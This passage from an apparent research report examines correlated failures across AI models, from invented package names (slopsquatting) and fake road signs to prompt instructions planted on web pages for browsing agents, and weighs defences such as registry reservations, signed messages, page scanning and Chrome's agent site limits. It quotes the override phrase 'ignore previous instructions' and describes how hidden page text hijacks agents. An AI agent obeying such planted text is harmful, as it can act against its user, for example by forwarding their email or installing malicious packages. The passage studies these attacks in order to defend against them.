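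Toups and colleagues measured how often systems fail on the same input, and Kim's measure adds whether they then fail in the same way. Steering many agents to one website requires them to fail on the same input and in the same way, but any kind of failure may be enough to stop a lot of cars.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much different similarities between models add to this agreement.

| Similarity between the two models | Hugging Face, percentage points | HELM, percentage points |
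|---|---:|---:|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Having the same maker therefore matters, but on HELM, where many of the models are commercial products, high accuracy matters about six times as much. Two companies that each buy the best model they can find, from different suppliers, may get less variety than they expect. One possible reason accurate models appear to fail together is that the answer key contains mistakes. When the key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer, and the leaderboard will count this as a shared error.

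Customers can't always tell how similar two products are. On the HELM benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers who compared them know of no public statement that the two are related.

A simulation used the CV ratings to estimate the effect on job applicants. Suppose 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants whom its model ranks highest. If all the firms use the same model, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If each firm ranks applicants at random, the figure is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the firms used a random mixture of real models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, far fewer than with one shared model but far more than with independent rankings. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case rejecting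 them was correct.

### When agreement only means that a question is hard

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a similar doubt about the whole field. They argue that nobody can say models agree too much without first deciding how much agreement to expect, and that this decision can determine the result. Garg and Raghavan had both helped make the original case, Garg through the study of language model errors and Raghavan through the hiring theorem.

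The simplest baseline uses only the models' accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and don't influence each other, then:

**Expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)**

Suppose two models take a test of 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each has a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 30% chance with a hard one, so each is right 60% of the time overall. On any given question, whether one model answers correctly is independent of whether the other does.

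| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All 100 | Expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both right | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 | 16 |
| One right, one wrong | 9 | 21 | 30 | 48 |

The models agree on 70 questions, while the formula predicts 52. All 18 extra agreements arise because some questions are harder than others. An analyst who knew only the models' accuracy would wrongly conclude that they shared a flaw, and would calculate a correlation of 0.375 between their failures.

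Difficulty could also explain much of the agreement on wrong answers, because one wrong option can be more tempting than the rest. If one wrong option on a HELM question attracted 76% of all mistakes and the other two 12% each, two independent models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option 61% of the time, almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues observed.

Jo and colleagues tested this on the same two leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. Once they allowed difficulty to vary, the excess correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

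In their second experiment, by contrast, OpenAI's models on HELM appeared completely uncorrelated when analysed alone, which is implausible for products of one company. The correlation among them reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The method infers a question's difficulty from the models' answers, so a question that every OpenAI model gets wrong looks hard until another model gets it right. If all the models on a leaderboard shared a blind spot, the method would misclassify it as question difficulty.

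The researchers can't say which explanation is correct for HELM. On Hugging Face, which has a wider range of developers, they found two clusters of models that tended to match the models' developers and families, but not their overall accuracy or their strength in particular subjects. The researchers conclude that some monoculture exists there. They also prove that a complicated enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to justify the choice of baseline instead of picking the one that fits best.

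Toups and colleagues deliberately left the difficulty of individual cases out of their baseline. They argued that a case that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person, and said they had no trouble labelling faces that all three commercial systems got wrong. This is a good reason not to excuse shared failures as inevitable, but it doesn't show that shared data or design caused them.

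#### A forecasting study

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) can also be interpreted differently depending on the choice of baseline. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the estimated probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

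That conclusion doesn't follow from the correlation alone. Suppose two people forecast events that happen half the time. Each tosses a separate coin and says 30% for heads and 70% for tails. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. For a fair comparison, human forecasters would have to answer the same 568 questions and have their errors measured the same way.

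All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias. Spiro also checked whether human forecasts on Metaculus had moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT was launched, and detected no influence. But with only 179 suitable questions, the test had about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

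### Invented software packages

Invented package names are an example of a shared error that an outsider can exploit. Programmers build software from *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails. But almost anyone can register an unused name, and if a criminal uploads malicious code under it, people and agents who later follow the same recommendation will install that code. The registry is part of the environment that all the models' users share, so the criminal doesn't have to tamper with a model. The attack is usually called *slopsquatting*, a name that *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) credits to Nesbitt's colleague Seth Larson.

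The attack depends on models inventing the same package name repeatedly. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package recommendations in these samples, 19.7% were for packages that didn't exist, under 205,474 different names. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended, and open models invented 21.7%.

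To measure how often a model repeats an invented name, the researchers chose 500 requests that had produced one and sent each request ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. In the remaining 18% or so, it came back some of the time. Anyone who repeats a request a few times can therefore tell which names are likely to recur.

Overlap between models looked much smaller, since 81% of the invented names each appeared in only one model's output. But this figure counts a name that appeared once the same as one that appeared hundreds of times.

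In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test in April 2026 on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, about the same as for the best models in the earlier study. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Earlier versions of the paper gave 127, a figure that still circulates, but Churilov corrected it in November after checking every name against the live registries.

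| | Different names | Times the models gave them | Average per name |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented by all five models | 104 | 2,699 | 26 |
| Invented by one to four models | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |

The 104 names are less than 5% of the invented names but account for 42% of the times a model gave an invented name. This is partly automatic, because a name that comes up often has more chances to appear in every model's output. Still, an attacker who could register only a few names would choose from these, which reach several companies' users at once.

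For each pair of models, between 17% and 34% of the names that either model invented were invented by both. The overlap was 18% for Anthropic's two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and highest, at 34%, for DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. In this case, having the same developer was a poor predictor of whether two models made the same mistakes.

Random choice can't explain the overlap, because there are practically unlimited possible names. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that models may learn the same informal names from the same tutorials, or extend a naming convention to packages that don't follow it, but an attacker doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

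Exploitation seems rare so far. Someone registered about 1% of the invented names within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. Attackers cannot register every name, because registries block some and reserve others for particular organisations.

An early test suggests how many people a successful attack might reach. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under an invented name, and it received 30,000 downloads in three months. Download counts can include automated copying, so probably fewer than 30,000 people had followed a model's advice.

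### Diversity as a defence

People protected systems by running several different versions of them long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the cost of writing every program several times mostly limited the method to safety-critical systems, and that cheap AI-written code has revived interest.

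The method's benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If three programs each fail independently on 1% of inputs, at least two of them fail together on about 0.03%, so a majority vote is more than 30 times as reliable as one program. If instead half of each program's failures are on inputs where all three fail, roughly as Toups and colleagues often found for the best commercial systems, the vote fails on about 0.51% of inputs and is only about twice as reliable as one program.

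In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether the 27 programs described earlier failed independently. Each program went through a million tests, and in a passage that Ganssle quotes, they reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Poor programming doesn't explain the result, since *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the programs as individually extremely reliable.

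When supporters of the method criticised the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Majority voting can still help if that hypothesis is false. When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI-written programs, voting removed about two-thirds of the failures.

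#### Different models trained on the same data

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out mathematically when additional models help. They consider several yes-or-no classifiers and show that the probability of all of them being wrong about the same person depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from randomness in training, such as the model's random starting point. If 10% of training runs on a typical dataset produce a model that gets a certain case wrong, the chance that five separately trained models all get it wrong is about 1 in 100,000. Adding models is therefore very effective against such errors, even when all the models are trained on the same data.

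Other errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and a bank trains its models on 1,000 past applicants. The probability that the training data contain nobody from the group is:

**0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%**

When that happens, nothing in the data distinguishes the group, and all the models may reject its members, no matter how many models the bank trains. With 5,000 past applicants, the probability falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that running more models on hard inputs gives "false security" unless the models learn from independent data. They also show that when the total data is fixed, training two models on separate halves can give a lower rate of joint failure than training one model on all of it and using that model twice.

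These theorems cover simple classification, not language models, but they suggest why buying from several suppliers may protect less than buyers expect. AI companies train on much of the same public text, which Spiro and Churilov both suggest may explain the overlaps they found. If no supplier's training data contain good examples of a certain trick, models from several suppliers could all miss it.

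A second model can also check the first model's output. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether package names were real, using names each model had invented and names invented by other models. GPT-4 Turbo identified 89% of its own inventions and 91% of the others', and the gap was at most six percentage points for all four models. The models caught many invented names, but they were not consistently better at catching those from other models. None of them could have detected whether a criminal had since registered a name.

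#### What ordinary errors reveal about attacks

Nearly all of this evidence concerns unprovoked mistakes, so it is only an indirect guide to deliberate attacks. Models that rarely make the same ordinary mistakes can still share a weakness that only an attacker would trigger. LayerX's game page fooled browser products from six companies, and nobody could have predicted that from a leaderboard of exam questions.

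Models that make similar mistakes can still differ under attack, because some developers train theirs much more heavily to resist planted instructions. Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models had the most errors in common on ordinary questions. But when Gray Swan took attacks that had worked on GPT-5 and reran them on Claude Opus 4.5, another leading model of the same period, nearly all of them failed.

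## Protecting roads, signs and maps

Defences built into the road don't depend on a car's software, so they still help when models from several suppliers share a weakness. The simplest is to inspect and repair signs and markings. Authorities and companies can also give cars a second source of information, such as a map or a radio message, to compare with their camera images. Many cars share those sources too, so an error in one can spread widely.

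### Inspection and upkeep

US road agencies follow the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the national standard for signs, signals and markings. The 11th edition took effect on 18 January 2024 (Federal Highway Administration, 2023). According to the Maryland Department of Transportation (2024), it was the first US regulatory standards document with guidance on preparing roads for automated vehicles.

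That guidance, Part 5 of the manual, is optional. The Texas transport department's version, *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025), advises agencies to fix or replace damaged signs promptly, remove unnecessary ones and consider lines at least 6 inches wide. It also advises them to remove outdated markings at roadworks as soon as practicable, because an automated vehicle can misread half-removed lines and take up the wrong position. California and Minnesota introduced their own editions of the manual, including Part 5, in January 2026, according to Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026) and MnLTAP's *Signs of the times*.

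Part 5 deals with wear and inconsistency, and the Texas text doesn't mention deliberate tampering. Good maintenance would still remove some alterations, such as stickers on a stop sign or the false lane markers that misled a Tesla. It would help less against the Dirty Road Patch, which looks like an ordinary repair, or a fake sign disguised as street art, which a sign inspector would have no reason to check.

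More frequent inspections also reduce the number of times vulnerable cars pass an altered sign. Suppose 50 vulnerable cars pass the sign each day, as in the earlier example, and nobody reports it. With one inspection a year, the alteration stays up for six months on average, and vulnerable cars pass it about 9,100 times. Monthly inspections cut that to about 760.

A separate federal rule covers how well lane lines reflect headlights at night. In *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2022), the Federal Highway Administration gave state and local agencies until 6 September 2026 to adopt a method for maintaining a minimum level of reflectivity on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. It set no deadline for replacing lines that fall below that level. It estimated the cost at $16 million in the first year and $29 million a year after that, and calculated that saving three lives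 a year would offset the cost.

The administration set the reflectivity levels for older human drivers but expects better lines to help automated vehicles too. But the rule does little against tampering, because an agency can comply by repainting its lines on a schedule, and a false line made of good reflective material would pass a reflectivity test.

Part 5 may also create a weakness. If an agency puts a machine-readable code on a sign to help automated vehicles, the Texas manual requires the code to be invisible to people. This keeps the sign clear for drivers, but a crew inspecting it by eye wouldn't notice a forged code, just as visitors to a web page don't notice hidden text. Part 5 doesn't require a way to authenticate the codes.

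### Comparing a sign with a map

Since July 2024, the European Union has required every new car to have intelligent speed assistance, which displays the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or tries to slow the car. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets carmakers use cameras, maps or both, and describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and an up-to-date map as the state of the art.

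If stickers hide a speed limit sign from the camera, the map can supply the limit. The map helps much less against a fake sign, because the Commission wants a numerical sign on the road to take precedence over any other information in the car. This rule lets cars follow the temporary limits that road crews put up, which no map contains, but it also lets a convincing fake override a correct map. Most of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested stored a sign after detecting it, so a single misreading might be enough to override the map.

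This kind of map check therefore works best against hidden signs, which are the less realistic threat to mixed traffic. A carmaker could design a driverless car to obey the lower of the two limits on the sign and the map. That would stop a fake sign from speeding the car up, but a fake 5 km/h sign could still make it slow down sharply.

The Commission recognises that people may vandalise or manipulate signs, but it leaves the driver responsible for obeying the law. The signs used in its approval tests must have no significant damage. A car passes the road test if it identifies the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% on each of three types of road. According to Sensors and Systems, the test drive is 400 km long, so a fake sign that misled a car for 300 metres would affect less than 0.1% of the distance.

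Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, found that measuring accuracy by distance also hides many ordinary mistakes (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). It drove three cars and measured how often each was right, both by distance and when the speed limit changed. The worst car was right for 91.3% of the distance but only 74.3% of the changes, and the best was right for 98.4% and 90.3%. All three sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in the UK, such as 15 mph and 100 mph.

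Thatcham wants carmakers to filter out impossible speed limits. Such a filter would be cheap and catch a crude fake, but not a fake sign showing an ordinary limit. A draft test protocol from the safety rating body Euro NCAP (2024) awards points for accuracy where the limit changes as well as over distance, which gives carmakers a reason to improve even where the law doesn't require it.

### The map as a shared input

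More than 60% of speed limits in Europe don't appear on any sign, according to Sensors and Systems. A driver has to know the default limit in a town, for example. On those roads, the car depends on its map and often has nothing to check it against.

Several carmakers may buy the same map, so an error in it could affect cars with different cameras. The mapping company HERE designed a map for any carmaker to use to meet the EU rules, as Highways News reported in *HERE launches Intelligent Speed Assistance map for carmakers*. Suppose 1,000 cars use a road each day, 100 from each of ten makers. Stickers that hide a sign from one maker's cameras affect 100 cars. If the road has no sign and all ten makers use the same map, one wrong entry could affect all 1,000.

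Using rival maps would help less if the mapping companies got their data from the same place. The European Transport Safety Council's *New legislation will boost availability of digital speed limit information* welcomes a proposal to make EU governments supply speed limits for their entire road networks, so that map makers have an official source. Official data should make maps more accurate on average, but a mistake in the data could appear in every map.

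The Commission addresses part of this risk by requiring carmakers that rely on maps to assess whether the data are reliable throughout the EU and to offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. Infrequent updates leave old errors in place, but they also slow the spread of new ones, because cars on the same road may have different versions of the map. A live connection can correct an error quickly, but it can also deliver one to every connected car at once, and it can fail. *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, part of a Kia owner's manual, lists errors in navigation data and unstable communication with the map server among the conditions that can affect the system.

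### False traffic on Waze and Google Maps

Ordinary users can change some of what a navigation app displays, because the app infers traffic from the movements of their phones. In 2014, students at the Technion, an Israeli university, used simulated drivers to make Waze report a traffic jam that didn't exist.

*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2016), by Gang Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, showed that simulated phones could make Waze automatically reroute trips by reporting false congestion and accidents, and could also track real users' movements. In Berlin in 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones along a nearly empty street, and Google Maps displayed the street as congested.

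These demonstrations show that false reports can change the map and the routes it suggests. They are weaker evidence of how many drivers would follow those routes, since the Santa Barbara team avoided places with other users and Weckert recorded only what the map displayed. The danger could be greater with a driverless fleet, because all the cars would take the suggested route unless their software rejected it. Misdirecting a fleet with false reports would combine two of the systemic traps that Franklin and colleagues list, the Sybil attack and the congestion trap.

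The Santa Barbara team proposed that phones near each other create authenticated records of having met. Over time, a real phone collects records from many others, whereas simulated phones can create them only with one another. The app could then look for groups with few links to the rest of its users. This might not have stopped Weckert, whose phones really were in the street. His trick would be easier to spot from the phones' movements, because 99 phones moving slowly in a space the size of a handcart are unlikely to belong to 99 drivers. Google said at the time that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but couldn't yet recognise travel by wagon.

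Records of who was near whom are also sensitive, so users would lose some privacy under this defence. Comparing the app's data with readings from traffic sensors in the road avoids that problem, but only works where an authority has installed sensors and shares the readings.

### Signed messages from the roadside

A roadside transmitter can tell cars directly about a closed lane or the state of a traffic light. To stop anyone else from sending false messages, engineers use digital signatures. The sender has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures. The US and European standards differ in detail but work in roughly the same way:

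1. A certificate authority gives the transmitter a certificate that contains its public key and sets out which kinds of message it may send, and for how long. It can also limit the area.
2. The transmitter writes a message, adds the time and place, and uses its private key to compute a signature from the contents.
3. It broadcasts the message and signature, with the certificate or a short reference to it.
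4. The car checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts, is still valid, and allows this kind of message.
5. The car checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed the message since the transmitter signed it, this check fails.
6. The car checks that the message is recent and makes sense, for instance by comparing it with the map and its own sensors.

These checks would catch a forged radio message, or an old one that someone had recorded and resent, but they don't prove that a message is true. If an intruder takes over the road authority's server, or an employee enters the wrong road, cars will receive false information with a valid signature. Similarly, the false Associated Press tweet spread from the agency's real account.

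Signed messages could also help a car judge a "Road Closed" sign, which the three-step method for vision-language models probably can't reject. A car could treat a sign with no matching message as a possible fake, but this works only if nearly all genuine closures have a message. Suppose one closure sign in 1,000 is fake, and fakes never have a message. If just one genuine sign in 1,000 also lacked a message, about half the signs without one would be genuine.

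| Genuine closures with a signed message | Chance that a sign without a message is fake |
|---:|---:|
| 30% | 0.14% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

Even if 99% of genuine signs send a digitally signed message, about ten out of eleven signs without one are genuine, so a car that ignored those signs would often drive into roadworks. Until almost all genuine signs send signed messages, the messages are better for warning cars about closures they might miss than for detecting fake signs.

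Coverage is far from complete. Volkswagen sells cars in Europe that can receive such messages, and Austria's motorway operator has installed transmitters, but neither the EU nor the United States requires new cars to have the equipment. TxDOT mentions roadside messages only as a complement to what a car detects itself at traffic lights, roadworks and level crossings. Someone also has to pay for the transmitters, protect the private keys inside roadside cabinets, and revoke the certificates of stolen equipment.

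### Live feeds of roadworks and outages

An authority can reach more cars at lower cost by publishing closures online. The US Department of Transportation supports the Work Zone Data Exchange, a voluntary common format that agencies can use to publish where and when roadworks take place. A feed like this could help keep cars out of closed freeway lanes like those Waymo's cars entered, if road crews update it when they start early or move the cones.

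After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo made an update that lets it mark a region as having no power. A public outage feed from the electricity company could give every operator the same warning. Cars would still need their cameras to check each traffic light, because some lights have backup batteries and others fail without a power cut. The feed should only change how a car responds to a light that its camera shows is dark, so that a false outage notice would have little effect at a junction where the lights were working.

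False closures are harder to contain. A car can't quickly check a closure several streets away, and avoiding the street is usually the safe choice. If every fleet reads the same feed, one closure entry, false or genuine, could send them all onto the same detour. Operators can reduce the crowding by spreading cars over several routes, and the feed's publisher can require a second person to approve the closure of a major road. This approval delays urgent warnings, so it suits planned roadworks better than crashes.

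### Signing a satellite signal

A map check also depends on the car locating itself correctly. Navigation satellites broadcast their orbits and the time, and a receiver works out its position from how long the signals take to arrive. *Spoofing* is transmitting false signals to mislead receivers. The European Commission (2025) reports daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres, especially around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. A spoofed car could look up the speed limit for the wrong road, and so could every other car in range of the transmitter.

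Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, began authenticating its free public signal on 24 July 2025. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), sends each piece of navigation data with a short code computed from the data and a secret key. Galileo publishes the key shortly afterwards, too late for a forger to use it. The receiver then recomputes the code and compares it with the one it received. It also uses a public key from the European GNSS Service Centre to check that the published key came from Galileo.

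If every receiver of a broadcast held the secret key from the start, a forger could extract it from one receiver and use it to deceive all the others. OSNMA prevents this by delaying the key's release, so any number of receivers can check the data, but none can use the keys it has received to forge the next message.

In *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), the centre reports that several manufacturers now support the service in professional receivers. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have an OSNMA-enabled tachograph, which records driving times. This protects the tachograph's record, but the vehicle's navigation or driving software may not use the same check. The speed assistance rules require any system with satellite positioning to work with Galileo, but that requirement doesn't cover authenticating the signal.

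OSNMA helps a receiver recognise false data, but the service centre acknowledges that it doesn't prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, in which a stronger signal drowns out the satellites. It authenticates only the data, not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to measure distance. Genuine data that arrive late can therefore still give a wrong position. Galileo is preparing a second service to authenticate the ranging signal, according to *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, and EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* lists a planned extension of OSNMA to GPS data.

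Rejecting unauthenticated data can keep cars from using a wrong position, but every car with this rule loses its satellite position when someone nearby jams the signal. Unless the cars can continue with their cameras and other sensors, they could stop and block the street.

### What the law covers

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, contains the main international rules on vehicle cybersecurity. Carmakers must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect it against them, and monitor vehicles on the road for attacks. Before they can sell a vehicle, they must show an approval authority that they have done this. The regulation has covered mass-produced new cars in the EU since July 2024, and the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency lists July 2026 as the date for existing small-series models. It has applied to new types of vehicle in Great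 Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The United States has not adopted it.

It is unclear whether the regulation covers a sticker on a road sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker doesn't tamper with any component. But its list of threats includes false radio messages and satellite signals, which also come from outside the car, and carmakers must also consider "other relevant threats" and the vehicle's interactions with external systems. An approval authority could reasonably argue that a picture designed to deceive the car's camera belongs in the same assessment, though the definition doesn't make this explicit.

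The regulation requires carmakers to record data that help investigators analyse attempted or successful attacks, but it doesn't specify that they must keep camera images. Images from just before a crash could reveal stickers that somebody had since removed.

Laws against tampering with signs apply to the attacker rather than the carmaker, whether the tampering misleads a person or a machine. California's Vehicle Code forbids defacing an official sign or attaching anything to it without authority, which plainly covers stickers on a stop sign. It also bans unofficial signs that imitate official ones or attempt to direct traffic. A roadside board reading "Proceed", like those in the CHAI experiments, would probably break that rule.

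Laws against imitating official signs are harder to apply to a poster that people see as street art but a car detects as a stop sign. Whether the poster "resembles" an official sign depends on whose perception counts, and legislators wrote these laws with human drivers in mind. In England and Wales, it is an offence to put something on or over a road, or interfere with a traffic sign, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The danger of an innocent-looking poster may not be obvious, but the court also has to consider what the accused knew, so someone who designed the poster to stop cars would find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

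These laws may deter people, but they don't get the poster taken down. A carmaker that discovers the poster can update its own cars, and Regulation 155 requires it to report new attacks to the approval authority. The regulation doesn't require the carmaker to tell the road agency, which could remove the poster and protect everyone else's cars too.

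## Protecting the web pages that agents read

On the web, as on the road, a company that detects an attack can update its own systems, but usually someone else has to remove the attack from the environment. Before an agent reads a page, the page may pass through the website's own software, a crawler, a search index and a browser. Different organisations run these, and each could stop some planted instructions.

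### Cleaning what users post

Websites already clean the text that visitors submit, mainly to keep out code that would run in other people's browsers. The same software can remove source-code comments, invisible characters and styling that hides text. A planted instruction then disappears or becomes visible to moderators and other users, who can report it.

Khodayari and colleagues found that only 1.4% of the instructions across all their sources were in comments and other user interactions, so cleaning comments would remove very few of them. It would help a larger share of sites, because comments account for 81 of the 285 affected hosts in the Common Crawl sample. Instructions in contributed material, such as job advertisements, appear on 2,058 pages, or 21% of the affected pages, but on only 25 hosts, so a couple of dozen job boards and marketplaces could clean up all of those pages.

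The owners of these sites have a good reason to act, because they didn't write the instruction and may not know it is there. But an owner who hides text to drive away scrapers won't remove it, and neither will a criminal who runs the site.

Visible instructions are harder to remove because they consist of ordinary words. A site that deleted every sentence containing "ignore previous instructions" would also delete parts of forum discussions about prompt injection and the test phrases that some employers use to catch automated job applications.

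### Scanning pages before agents read them

When a search engine adds a page to its index, it could scan the page for planted instructions. Several assistants may rely on the same index, so a single scan could protect all their users.

False alarms are the main difficulty in scanning web pages for prompt injections. When Google searched Common Crawl for phrases typical of these attacks, most matches were harmless text, such as research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

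In Khodayari's data, the phrases matched text on 999 Common Crawl hosts, but only 285 of those hosts had a confirmed instruction. A search engine that dropped every matching host would also lose 714 with no confirmed instruction.

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms, because planted instructions are so rare. Suppose it catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent pages. At the rate of 8 affected pages per million in Common Crawl, each million pages would produce about 7.6 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones:

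**Share of alarms that are correct = 7.6 ÷ (7.6 + 1,000) ≈ 0.8%**

This detector would flag two to three million harmless pages in each of Common Crawl's monthly releases, far too many for people to check. It would have to flag no more than about eight harmless pages per million for even half of its alarms to be correct.

Some genuine instructions to AI systems are also harmless. For example, Google found requests for AI summaries to include useful context. A filter that removed all text addressed to machines would delete these requests, along with owners' notices forbidding anyone to train a model on their work.

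Mistakes do less harm if the index removes only the suspicious passage instead of the whole page. The index could also withhold all text that a browser wouldn't display, which requires no judgement about meaning. But some of that text is useful, such as the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind people.

Scanning for known phrases is a weak defence against a determined attacker. David C warns developers against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A page can also change after the scan, so an agent that opens it later will receive a version that hasn't been scanned.

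### Shared blocklists

Browser makers have shared lists of dangerous sites for years. Several browsers, for example, use Google's Safe Browsing list to warn users about phishing and malware. Franklin and colleagues propose, but don't test, a similar reputation system for agents that would score each domain on whether it has hosted malicious content.

A blocklist could have helped against the fake software library that Zscaler found, because the whole site existed to deceive visitors. Blocklists work much less well against instructions in comments on reputable sites. The 81 hosts with such comments had only 127 affected pages in total, so blocking whole sites would harm the owners and readers of many clean pages. Listing individual pages avoids this, but the list then has to be updated as new comments appear.

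Reputation scores also favour established sites. A criminal can register a new domain whenever the old one gets a bad score, and if agents respond by avoiding new domains, honest new sites lose visitors. Whoever maintains the list needs to let site owners appeal, and to check that the content a page serves to agents is clean, as well as what human reviewers see.

### Limiting what an agent can do

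Browsers can reduce the damage from an instruction that gets past every filter, for example by limiting which sites an agent can reach. In the least restrictive designs examined in the University of Washington study *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a hostile page could use the agent to act on other sites in the user's name.

Google has added a limit to Chrome on which sites an AI agent can use. For each task, the browser keeps one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also act, according to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*. If a user asks the agent to compare hotels and book one, it might be able to read a review site and act on a booking site. An instruction planted in a review to forward the user's email would fail because the email service would be on neither list.

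In Chrome, a second model checks each action before the agent takes it. According to Google Cloud, this model receives only metadata about the proposed action, which it compares with the user's goal, so untrusted text on the page can't reach it directly. Chrome also asks the user to confirm critical steps.

The site lists can't prevent harm within a permitted site. If a false review persuades the agent to book a worse hotel, the booking is on a permitted site and looks like what the user asked for. The second model may not catch the problem, since it doesn't read the review. An agent could also copy private information from a site it is allowed to read to one where it is allowed to write.

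Strict lists will sometimes block legitimate work, such as when a booking site sends the customer to an unfamiliar payment service. Asking the user to approve each exception solves this, but people who see many requests may start to approve them without reading, which Franklin and colleagues describe as "approval fatigue".

David C recommends a stricter rule, which he credits to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model processing someone's text would have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's comment could not use its user's email or bank account. This would prevent the worst thefts however the comment was worded, but it would also rule out much of what people want from an agent, such as reading an invoice and paying it.

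### Reserving package names

Package registries can reserve the package names that models invent so that criminals can't register them. If a model recommends a reserved name, the installation fails and the programmer or agent has to look for the right package.

Reserving a short list of names could cover many of the cases in which a model invents one. In Churilov's test, the 104 names that all five models invented accounted for 42% of the times a model gave an invented name. Covering the rest would have required reserving another 2,178 names. New models may invent different names, so someone would have to repeat the test regularly, and honest developers could no longer use the reserved names.

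GitHub, which runs npm, and the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, would have to make these decisions. Both already remove malicious packages, but this doesn't protect anyone who installed one before it was removed, so some programmers set their tools to ignore packages published in the last few days.

### Letting websites recognise agents

*Web Bot Auth*, a proposed standard, lets a website check which company's agent is asking for a page. Many agents now give a name in the header of each request, but anyone can copy that name. Some companies also publish the internet addresses their agents use, which small developers who rent servers can't easily do.

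*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a solution that uses digital signatures, like the signed messages from roadside transmitters. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address in the request. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and stores the key for later requests. The signature covers at least the site's name and an expiry time, which should be no more than 24 hours away. If it covers nothing else about the request, anyone who intercepts the signature can reuse it on any page of that site until it expires.

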